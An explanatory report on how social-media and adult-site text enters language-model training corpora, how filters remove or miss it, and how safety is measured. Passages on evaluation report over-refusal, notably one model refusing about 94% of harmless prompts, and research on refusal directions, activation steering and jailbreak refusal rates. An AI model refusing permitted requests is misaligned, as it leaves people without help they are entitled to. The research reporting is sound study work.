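# How training on social-media and adult-site content affects the safety of chatbots

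## How training data shapes what a chatbot says and refuses

The chatbots in wide use today run on large language models. These models learn by processing trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusting their internal numbers until they predict the next token well. Most of the training text comes from the public web, which includes social-media posts, forum threads and pornography. Some developers also own a platform's archive of posts or pay for access to one.

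A model trained on a great deal of abusive and explicit writing may reproduce it or produce more of it on request. Whether it does depends on more than the text. After the first stage of training, developers train the model again, give it standing instructions, and often check its messages with separate programs. Judging whether a data source is responsible for a chatbot's behavior therefore requires knowing what was done to the model after that first stage, as well as the data's provenance (the record of where the text came from, how the developer obtained it and what the developer did to it).

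### From source text to a reply

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to trace how training data shapes what a chatbot says and refuses, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public.

The team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. It then applied filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents or passages from training data. These removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, along with pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier sorted these into 24 topics, including "Adult Content". That label comes from a general-purpose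 scheme, but some pages presumably fell under it, since a blocklist matches pages by address and explicit writing also appears on sites that no list names.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes filtering, which keeps or drops a document, from mixing, which sets how often each kind of document counts. After filtering, the Olmo team trained many small models on different mixtures, chose the proportions predicted to give the best test scores, and let the highest-quality pages appear up to seven times. The resulting mixture leans heavily towards science and software. A source can therefore pass every filter and still make up very little of the training data.

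Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then ran over almost six trillion tokens. A shorter stage, which the team calls midtraining, followed on 100 billion tokens of selected and machine-written text. This produced a base model, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. Post-training adds that through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, about 90,000, or 4%, come from three safety datasets. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from one safety-tuning set and reports that most of those containing a refusal open with a stock phrase and then give a reason.

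Once the chatbot is in service, a system prompt and filters also affect what it says. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's first message. The filters are separate classifiers that block a request or withhold a reply. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this final check as the last line of defence and notes that some systems return a canned answer when they detect a sensitive topic.

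A refusal, in which the model declines a request, can arise at nearly every one of these points. A filter may return a canned answer without any decision by the model. A system prompt can forbid a subject that the same model discusses freely elsewhere. Post-training is the usual source, and a few years ago it seemed to be the only one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but this is no longer generally true. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three newer base models with direct harmful requests, and the models refused between 29.5% and 97.5% of them. The paper suggests that this is because developers now filter pretraining text for safety or add safety examples to it. Olmo 3's midtraining mix, for example, contains 1.1 billion tokens of instruction data originally assembled for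 post-training.

Filtering can also leave a model with no training on a subject, so it may decline a request because it lacks the knowledge to answer. A user who receives "I can't help with that" can't tell this knowledge refusal from a safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained the two kinds separately and found that the model lost much of its general ability when safety refusals were taught first, but kept it when knowledge refusals were taught first.

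Later training can greatly change how often a chatbot refuses, even when the pretraining text stays the same. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as version 3.1. On a test of harmful jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals), the share that the model refused rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. A difference in refusals between two chatbots is therefore very weak evidence about their corpora unless their later training was the same.

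### How posts and adult material get in

Web crawls collect both social-media and adult-site content, mostly without anyone choosing to include either. The two overlap, so a filter meant to remove pornography can also remove ordinary conversation. For example, the pipeline in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a blocklist of about 3.7 million adult entries, created to control internet access in schools. The list includes several social networks because their users post adult content. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filters adult content by web address alone, because filters based on page text also tend to discard legal, medical and minority writing.

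Posts can also come straight from a platform, under a licence or because one company controls both the platform and the chatbot, as with Grok and the social network X. These posts do not pass through a web crawl's address filters, so they get only the screening the developer adds. The developer may also rewrite posts so heavily that seeing the platform in a list of sources gives a reader almost no idea of the text's tone. For Olmo 3, the team selected subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) of academic relevance and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite their posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9% of the midtraining tokens.

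Users' conversations with chatbots are another source of training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 fine-tuning mix, in which 302,406 of the 2.1 million examples, about one in seven, come from WildChat, a public collection of such conversations. Anything people type can enter the training data this way, including requests for explicit or abusive writing. For the reasoning models, however, the Olmo team kept users' prompts and generated new answers with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. WildChat also helped determine which web pages the model trained on, because it served as a sample of good text for the classifier that scored them.

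Finally, developers pay people to write or label hostile material. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, for which crowdworkers used either abusive or innocent lines to try to draw offensive messages from dialogue models. A model learns to predict the insults in a web crawl during pretraining, but a safety dataset can use the same insults as prompts to which the model learns a civil answer, or as labelled examples of what to avoid. A combined count of insults in both kinds of data would therefore have no clear meaning.

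### Knowledge, tendency and compliance

Training data can affect which facts, words and genres a model can reproduce or recognise, what it tends to write when nobody has asked for anything objectionable, and what it does when somebody asks for it outright. People arguing about data sources often conflate these effects.

Training data affect a chatbot's knowledge most directly. Albalak and colleagues write that a model will generally do well on new text of a kind that is densely represented in its training data. Studies measure a model's tendencies by giving it an opening and scoring the continuation. Deng and colleagues describe one such test set, with 100,000 openings from web text, and also report a finding that language models were three times likelier to express agreement with a toxic remark than with a neutral one. Such agreement is a conversational habit that needs no special knowledge.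 Post-training addresses compliance most deliberately.

The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 nearly tripled the model's refusals of harmful jailbreaks without reducing its knowledge of weapons. Ettinger and colleagues ran a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.3% between the two versions. Nobody has shown the same pattern for explicit writing, but there is no obvious reason why it should work differently.

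In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activations of three chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply begins. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to wrongly refuse or comply. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. For example, harmless requests that the models refused grouped with other harmless requests at the first position and with other refused requests at the second.

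The grouping alone could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it with activation steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. They added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a harmless request, and a model would normally answer no. Steering along the direction for harmfulness changed the answer to yes, while steering along the direction for refusal left it at no, apparently because "no" is itself typical of refusals. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal for harm hardly changed. A model can therefore contain ample information about explicit material, represent a request for it accurately, and still refuse, because refusal depends on a separate signal. The same separation also makes it possible for a model to refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal.

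That signal seems rather narrow. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the decision to refuse passes through a bottleneck of 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four model designs it examined, and in an Olmo model it showed no detectable link to the direction behind moral judgements. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that adjusting an internal feature for sentence form could raise or lower refusal, and that over 80% of the sentences in Olmo 3's post-training data are imperatives. The model may therefore refuse a request in another form less strongly, whatever its content. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three post-training methods on three models and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how the model computes a refusal.

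Later training teaches a model which requests to refuse, but pretraining also contributes to refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that the internal direction behind refusal already exists in base models and that safety training makes use of it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that a base model made to begin its reply with a refusal will often continue refusing, because ordinary language already contains that pattern. Pretraining data may also affect how long the results of later training last. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) cites experiments in which mixing target data into pretraining changed how well a later-trained capability survived further fine-tuning.

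### A small source can govern a particular context

The share of a source in the whole corpus is a poor guide to its influence in any one conversation. An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a forum supplies 1% of the training text, and that a certain phrase is 200 times likelier there than elsewhere. A model that predicts well has to treat the phrase as a clue to what kind of text it is continuing. By Bayes' rule, the weight it should give to the forum's style after the phrase is

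weight = (share × 200) ÷ (share × 200 + (1 − share)).

With a share of 0.01, this is 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 67%, up from 1% before the phrase appeared. If the developer removes nine-tenths of the forum, its share falls to about 0.1%, and the weight after the phrase becomes 0.2 ÷ 1.199, or about 17%. The tenfold cut in text reduces the forum's influence only about fourfold in this context, and its weight is still far larger than its share. A forum with a more peculiar vocabulary would keep more of its influence. If the phrase were 2,000 times more likely there, the reduced share would again give 67%.

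This arithmetic is a simplification, because real models learn patterns that many sources share, and post-training shifts the weights again. But it explains how a small source can leave average behaviour unchanged and still dominate what a model writes after a slur, forum slang or the opening line of an erotic story. A test that uses only ordinary prompts would miss this effect.

### How researchers measure safety

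Research on these questions relies mainly on three kinds of measure. One is the toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text abusive or offensive. It is easy to compute and suits tests of what a chatbot tends to say. It works badly when a reply is offensive because of what it answers. Deng and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you", which is harmless by itself but not in reply to a racist remark. Models' safety scores on toxicity tests also bunch together near the top of the scale. In one such test that Ettinger and colleagues ran, OpenThinker3-7B, an open reasoning model, scored 97.4 out of 100 for safety, but it scored only 26.7 on HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests.

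Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies, so lower is safer. The rate depends on which requests are tested and how the answers are judged. Some studies, including Zhao and colleagues', count refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an evasive reply without one counts as compliance. Many others use a classifier such as WildGuard. A judging policy that *Jagged Judges* (2026) derives from WildGuard's guidelines puts explicit sexual content in the same category of harm as hate speech. Yet *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) lists no published definition for WildGuard's "Sexual Content" category, only a name and counts. A chatbot that writes lawful erotica at an adult's request can therefore be scored as a safety failure. By contrast, the harms that Ettinger and colleagues list for HarmBench include cybercrime,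 harassment and copyright infringement but no separate category for sexual content, so a good HarmBench score is weak evidence of how a model handles explicit writing.

Over-refusal needs its own test, with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a common choice, has 250 such prompts, built around things like figures of speech and words with two meanings. Ettinger and colleagues' results for three reasoning and chat models show how over-refusal can be hidden when its score is averaged with others.

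| Test (all figures in %) | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak prompts refused | 25.6 | 71.7 | 99.6 |
| Harmless prompts in the same style answered | 99.7 | 92.3 | 5.7 |
| XSTest accuracy | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Average over six safety tests | 68.8 | 83.6 | 88.5 |

K2-V2, from the open-source project LLM360, has the best average, but it refused about 94% of harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. The XSTest score barely reflects this problem, partly because it also gives credit for refusing 200 unsafe prompts. The XSTest categories that Ettinger and colleagues name also don't include fiction with sexual themes or questions about sexual health, where over-refusal matters most for this subject.

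### Lawful adult content, non-consensual imagery and child abuse material

"Adult content" in a data audit can mean several things that have little in common ethically or legally. Lawful adult content, made by and for consenting adults, raises questions of taste, age and setting. A developer may keep it in the corpus so that the model can discuss sex competently, but still bar the model from writing it in a product for schools. Whether the model refuses such requests is a product choice on which reasonable companies differ.

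Non-consensual intimate imagery is made or shared without the consent of the real person it shows. A filter for explicitness cannot detect the lack of consent, because the picture or caption may look the same as a lawful one, so where the material came from matters more than what it contains. Child sexual abuse material records a crime against a child, and possessing it is a crime in most countries. There is no case for keeping even a small share of it in training data, and a developer that finds it has legal duties beyond removing it from the dataset.

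The usual detection tools only partly reflect these differences. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CommonPool, a large public set of web images with captions, found that 1.03% of samples came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare labels as unsafe for work. Removing those sites would be simple but would miss some explicit material. For child abuse images, dataset builders can compare digital fingerprints with lists held by child-protection organisations. This method finds only known images, so a dataset with no matches may still contain unknown abuse images, or images of adults that someone shared without consent.

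A text model could in principle write sexual material about children even if its corpus contained none, by combining what it learned from adult fiction with what it learned about children elsewhere. Cleaning the data is therefore not enough on its own, and the model must refuse such requests whatever its corpus contained.

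## How much social-media and adult text is in training corpora

Common Crawl supplies most of the text in most open corpora, so researchers usually estimate how much pornography or abuse a model was trained on by counting it in a sample of the crawl. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) did this for the November and December 2020 snapshot. Its figures are out of date because developers now combine many later snapshots and put them through more filters, but the study is still useful because it shows how much the estimate depends on the method of counting.

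The two researchers sampled 1% of the snapshot's files, which came to 5.8 million pages after a language filter. To find sexual content, they searched for terms they had compiled from adult sites. At least one term appeared on 2.36% of pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%. For hate speech, they compared three tools. A list of hateful terms flagged 6.38% of pages when they required three matches and 17.78% when they required only one. HateSonar, a classifier trained on forum and Twitter posts, flagged 4.02%. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media, flagged 5.24%.

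The tools disagreed about which pages were hateful, even though the last two figures are close to the 6.38%. The word list flagged slurs, while HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups, so the shares for hate speech and sexual content overlap and can't be added together.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common quality filter that measures each page's perplexity, or how badly a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts its text. Three or more sexual terms appeared in 0.42% of the third of pages most like Wikipedia, against 3.11% of the third least like it. DELIMIT's hate speech figures for the same two groups were nearly equal, at 5.77% and 5.66%. A hateful essay can be as fluent as an encyclopaedia article, while pornographic pages tend to be badly written or full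 of keywords.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent work classifies pages with a language model instead of word lists. For *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The last two are filtered corpora built from Common Crawl. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every page as safe, topical or toxic in each of five areas of harm. A topical page discusses a harmful subject, as a guide to sexual health might, and a toxic page promotes or embodies the harm. The scheme counts even lawful pornography as toxic.

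| Share of pages (%) | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, toxic | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sexual, topical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Hate and violence, toxic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hate and violence, topical | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Any of the five harms, toxic | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Any of the five harms, topical | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

The figure for sexual content in Common Crawl is close to the 2021 figure, so roughly 2% of pages seems a fair estimate for the unfiltered English web. The two audits' figures for hate speech differ by a factor of about twenty. Much of that gap must come from definitions, since a news report that quotes a slur matches a word list, but Mendu and colleagues class it as only topical. Their labeller also misses much hate speech.

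The classifier was tested on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. When it flagged a page as toxic for hate or violence, it was right 73% of the time, and it found 61% of such pages. For sexual content, the figures were 89% and 87%. Those scores are good, but 41 of the 491 test pages (8%) were toxic sexual pages, a far higher share than on the web. Where such pages are rare, even a few false alarms per thousand ordinary pages would make up much of the total flagged. The 0.5% estimate for C4 is therefore less reliable than the 2.2% for Common Crawl.

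The share of toxic sexual pages in FineWeb is less than half that in the raw crawl, but the overall share of toxic pages is almost the same. The main reason is that the share of pages about self-inflicted harm, mostly extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, rises from 0.9% to 1.6%. It rises because the filters removed shopping sites and other low-quality text, so the remaining pages make up more of the total.

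All of this concerns English. For other languages, the newest audits are better at finding bad material than at measuring how much there is. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, argue that small samples can miss rare but concentrated clusters of toxic text. They indexed all the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text in a version of FineWeb-2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb, that had been filtered for a Swiss language model, and searched it for slurs and curses. The number of matches for a curse does not measure how much abuse a corpus contains, because a page can match without being abusive. The German phrase for "shut your trap" returned a joke encyclopaedia, a translation page and a shop selling a mug printed with it. One of the top results had a pornographic web address but text about a rapper.

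*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) used an AI agent to look for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. Several of the document groups the agent singled out consisted of adult spam, even though the corpus flags pages that match a list of profanities. This is evidence that adult spam remains in a current corpus in a smaller language, but it doesn't show how much of the corpus is adult spam.

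### Reddit as a judge of web pages

Social media can shape a training corpus even when the corpus includes no posts. To build WebText, the corpus for its 2019 language model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3 (roughly, votes for minus votes against). Using votes to select pages was cheaper than paying human editors. WebText has about 8 million documents, and OpenAI later used an expanded version for GPT-3.

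*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured toxicity in WebText and in OpenWebText, a public replica, using Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier. Counting documents that scored at least 0.5 as toxic, it found that 4.3% of WebText was toxic, against 2.1% of OpenWebText. This is surprising, because OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits when it built WebText, and the makers of OpenWebText had not. The two teams collected links from different periods, which may explain some of the difference.

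The researchers then traced documents in the replica back to the subreddits where users had posted them. At least 212,000, or 3%, had appeared in communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined (put behind a warning, with restricted access). Because the two corpora overlap, the researchers could also show that GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined political forum, and at least 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, a banned one. They could give only minimums for GPT-2 because WebText came without web addresses.

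A vote on Reddit mostly shows what the members of one subreddit like, so a hostile article can easily collect three votes in a hostile community. The three-vote rule then treats it the same as a well-liked science article. Gehman and colleagues add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so the rule also affects whose interests and language a model learns from. They acknowledge that their toxicity figures are also biased, because classifiers such as Perspective overrate the toxicity of African American English and of text that mentions minorities.

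### Reddit as a source

Few developers publish a breakdown of their corpus by source. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) gives one for the three-trillion-token English corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for an earlier generation of its Olmo models.

| Source in Dolma | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2,479 | 81.0% | 85.5% |
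| GitHub (code) | 411 | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Reddit | 89 | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Semantic Scholar (papers) | 70 | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 6.0 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Reddit's share is small, but it is about twenty times Wikipedia's. It triples when measured in documents rather than tokens, because posts are short, so a platform's share should be reported with its unit. (Elsewhere in their paper, Soldaini and colleagues put the Reddit part at 80 billion tokens, which would make it 2.6%.) The table understates the total share of social media because the corpus also includes forum threads and blog comments from Common Crawl.

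Dolma's Reddit posts are an unrepresentative sample of the site. The team started with an archive covering December 2005 to March 2023. It removed comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than 3 votes, opening posts shorter than 400 characters, and anything that users had marked "over 18" or that authors or moderators had deleted. It also excluded 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of adult material. These filters would remove quick insults, unpopular remarks and most erotica.

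Dolma's Reddit data also lost most of its conversational structure. The team trained small models on three versions of the data: whole threads, partial threads, and each post or comment as a separate document. Dolma uses the last version because it gave the best scores on tests of general ability. A model that reads a reply without the message it answers has less chance to learn how people on Reddit respond to provocation, although it can still pick up their vocabulary and opinions.

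Other open corpora have no separate social-media part. According to Soldaini and colleagues, RedPajama v2 and the corpus used to train the Falcon models come entirely from Common Crawl. Measuring Reddit's share of such a corpus requires sorting its pages by web address.

### PAGnol and "Bonjour je suis"

In a French case from 2021, a small amount of explicit text in the training data apparently affected what a model wrote. *PAGnol* (Launay, Tommasone et al., 2021) describes a family of French models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, built mostly by the company LightOn. The team first trained on OSCAR, a corpus that sorts Common Crawl pages by language but does no further filtering. When they tried out the resulting model, it produced offensive and explicit text without being asked to. The opening "Bonjour je suis" ("Hello I am") often led to pornography.

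A 2021 audit by Caswell and colleagues estimated that 0.5% of OSCAR's French text was explicit. Even that small a share could matter. By Bayes' rule, if "Bonjour je suis" were about 200 times likelier in explicit text than elsewhere, explicit text would account for about half of the phrase's continuations. Such a ratio is plausible because personal advertisements and webcam profiles tend to open with a greeting and a self-description, and news articles don't. But nobody has measured the ratio for this phrase.

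The team then switched to CCNet, another selection from Common Crawl, for all its main models. CCNet keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, using the kind of perplexity filter that Luccioni and Viviano tested. In their sample, pages with three or more sexual terms were less than a third as common in the most Wikipedia-like third as they were overall. A similar reduction in French would be consistent with the team's decision to switch, although the filter may well not have reduced hate speech.

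The comparison is good evidence that a model trained on OSCAR wrote pornography unprompted, but much weaker evidence that the 0.5% caused this or that removing it fixed the problem. The two corpora were almost the same size, at 33 and 32 billion tokens, but CCNet's filter removes every kind of text that is unlike Wikipedia, including spam, lists and chat, so explicit text was only one of many things that changed. Personal introductions probably became rarer too, and the vocabularies differed slightly. The main weakness is that Launay and colleagues don't report how many continuations they read, how many were pornographic, or how often the CCNet models did the same with the same opening. They promised a more detailed comparison and released two of the OSCAR models so that others could study them.

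### What a vocabulary reveals about a closed model

OpenAI does not publish its chatbots' training data, but it does publish their vocabularies, the full lists of their tokens. A tokenizer builds such a list from a large sample of text, usually by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A long phrase therefore becomes a single token only if it was very common in the sample. Tokens are numbered in order of merging, so a low number generally means a frequent token.

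In 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Chinese speakers noticed that many of the model's longer Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, gambling and pornography. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, took this as a sign that OpenAI had not cleaned its Chinese data properly, according to press reports recounted in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this pollution in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Twelve Chinese speakers, six with doctorates, labelled all of the more than 1,600 tokens longer than two Chinese characters. When a token's meaning was unclear, they searched for it on Google and checked whether at least three of the first five results were pornographic or about gambling. They classed 773 tokens, or 46.6%, as polluted. Gambling accounted for 27.7% of the long tokens and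 adult content for 13.2%. The other polluted tokens included phrases such as "watch online", which are harmless in themselves. The polluted share was lower in models from Chinese developers, at 1% for Qwen and 0.17% for DeepSeek, partly because their vocabularies contain thousands more ordinary Chinese words.

Using a list of tokens to estimate how much of the training data is polluted takes more assumptions. The researchers trained tokenizers on open corpora, where they could count how often each token occurred, and fitted a curve relating a token's ID number to its frequency. When they checked the method on mC4, an open multilingual corpus, it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, nearly half more than the true figure of 2.14%. Its breakdown into pornography, gambling and other categories was even less reliable.

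Researchers estimated that about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data came from pages mentioning one Japanese adult-film performer, whose Chinese name is token 185,946 in the model's vocabulary. From the token's number, they estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They then used the name's share of the text on a typical page mentioning her to estimate how common such pages were. To test the result, they mixed pages of this kind into an open corpus at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o.

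This test shows that 0.5% is consistent with the vocabulary, provided that the rest of OpenAI's data resembles the open corpus. Zhang and colleagues say they have no ground truth. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't give the share of pornography, because it covers only one performer and a page that mentions her may be an ordinary one with spam attached. Their example from mC4 is a news page with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times, mostly in text added at the top and bottom. They also claim that GPT-4o's data contains her name 2.6 times as often as a polite word for "hello", but this looks like an artefact of their formula, which weights each token by its length. The two tokens have nearly the same number, so the curve should give them similar frequencies, but the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

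A more serious uncertainty is whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text. Developers can build a vocabulary from a separate sample; DeepSeek, for instance, used one of just 24 gigabytes. OpenAI may have done this before cleaning its data, in which case the polluted tokens would come from text that GPT-4o hardly trained on. The model's behaviour gives this some support. It succeeded 88.0% of the time when asked to explain normal long tokens, but only 43.7% of the time with polluted ones, which it often failed even to repeat. Zhang and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the phrases appeared in pretraining but not in later training. They point out that when the model is given one polluted token it tends to produce others, as if it had learned to associate them. The two explanations imply very different amounts of pornography in the training data, and the vocabulary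 doesn't show which is right.

### From presence to behaviour

Even an exact count of this text would not show how it affects a model. Before PAGnol, other researchers had used the OSCAR corpus to train CamemBERT, a French model that fills in missing words, and Launay and colleagues note that light filtering had been good enough for models of that type. The pornography in OSCAR became a visible problem only when a model trained on the corpus was used to generate open-ended text.

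Abusive output may come from sources other than social media. Gehman and colleagues compared GPT-2, which was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, with GPT-1, an earlier model of similar size trained on books. Without a prompt, GPT-1 produced highly toxic text sooner than GPT-2 did. They suggest that this is because the books were themselves quite toxic.

Besides studying corpora, Mendu and colleagues gave six base models 10,376 openings from web pages and found that about 27% of the results were toxic, with sexual content the most frequent category. The rate was 76% when the opening was already toxic, but the labeller judged the opening and continuation together, so some of that toxicity came from the opening. More importantly, they did not vary the training data, so their results don't show whether models trained on less pornography would produce less toxic text. Testing this would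 require training otherwise identical models on versions of the same corpus with different amounts of toxic content, which they list as future work.

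## What data filters remove, miss and wrongly discard

Developers mostly use four kinds of filter to keep abusive and explicit text out of a corpus: lists of web addresses, lists of words, tests of similarity to reference text, and trained classifiers. They tend to run the faster filters first so that the slower ones have less text to process. Each kind uses different information, so each makes different mistakes with the text that is hardest to sort: explicit fiction, sexual-health advice, slang, and insults that a writer quotes to criticise them.

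### Web addresses

A filter that uses a list of blocked web addresses removes pages by site, regardless of their content. It removes an erotic story from a site devoted to erotica but keeps the same story on a general blogging platform. It also keeps slang, quoted insults and a clinic's sexual-health advice, unless the site they appear on is on the list.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a blocklist with about 4.6 million entries. More than 4.5 million are adult sites and only 390 fall under hate and racism, so it is almost entirely a pornography filter. When the RefinedWeb team tested it on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). The team then checked every site with more than 4,000 matches and found that some were harmless pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. They took the wrongly listed sites off the blocklist. There were fewer than 100, but they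 accounted for a significant part of the matches because each had so many pages.

The team also searched web addresses for words that suggest adult content, to catch sites the list had missed. A word like "groupsex" flagged an address even inside a longer string, while milder words such as "sex" and "webcam" counted only if at least two appeared. The team kept "ass" off the strictest word list because it occurs in "Massachusetts".

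FineWeb also filters by web address to reduce adult material, but a significant number of toxic or harmful documents remain, according to its datasheet in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Mendu and colleagues found that the toxic sexual pages in raw Common Crawl are mainly explicit pornography, while those left in FineWeb and C4 are more often racy descriptions of people. Such descriptions can appear on almost any site, so a blocklist of addresses is unlikely to catch them.

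### Word lists

The best-known word list is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4 excludes every page that contains even one word on the list. Since the list includes "sex", this rule removes sexual-health advice along with explicit fiction. It also removes threads in which friends swear at each other and articles that print a slur to discuss it, but it keeps hateful pages that avoid the listed words.

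For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the pages this rule had removed into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be harmless.

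They also used a model trained on 60 million tweets to classify each page by dialect of English. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model infers dialect from vocabulary, so it may have put some pages in the first two groups because they contained the swearwords that got them removed. That would exaggerate the gap, though it seems unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference.

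Filters that use word lists often match text that has nothing to do with abuse. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran several filters over sentences about people from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. One of the most common matches for C4's list was "dick", presumably in part because it is also a man's name. The most common matches for Hatebase, a list of slurs, included "slave" and "married to".

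Some developers now use word lists more cautiously. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a small German-first model whose developers used the German and English versions of the "Dirty, Naughty" list but removed a text only if its proportion of profane words passed a threshold. This rule should keep a long health guide but may remove a short social-media post with one swearword. For *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English web corpus, developers tried to leave out words that would cause too much text to be deleted, and added two classifiers to find what the list missed.

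C4's word list missed a good deal of toxic language. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found toxic language in 5.75% of C4's documents using a classifier, but in only 0.01% using a different word list. The classifier's figure is probably too high, because a whole document was counted if a single sentence looked toxic.

### Why most removed pages can be harmless

Even a fairly accurate filter can flag mostly the wrong documents when its target is rare, so Dodge and colleagues' 31% doesn't necessarily mean that C4's filter was very inaccurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of a million documents are explicit, and that a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 explicit documents and 19,800 others, so only about 31% of the flagged documents would be explicit.

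| | Explicit | Not explicit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Left | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |

Only 9,000 (31%) of the 28,800 documents the filter removed are explicit. Yet it cut the explicit share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1% and removed only 2% of the non-explicit documents.

The harm from wrongly discarding documents depends on which ones are lost. Random losses matter little in a large corpus. But if 5,000 of the documents give sexual-health advice and the filter flags 60% of them, the corpus loses 3,000 of those pages. The overall error rate could still be 2%, so a developer who checks only that rate would not notice the loss.

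### Similarity to reference text

Perplexity filters favour pages that resemble Wikipedia. A related method trains a classifier to tell reference pages from random web pages and keeps those that look like reference pages. Both methods select mostly for style. They are likely to remove explicit fiction because stories don't read like an encyclopaedia, and they may remove harmless short stories for the same reason. They may also remove slang. They should keep sexual-health advice written in plain expository prose, and essays that quote insults.

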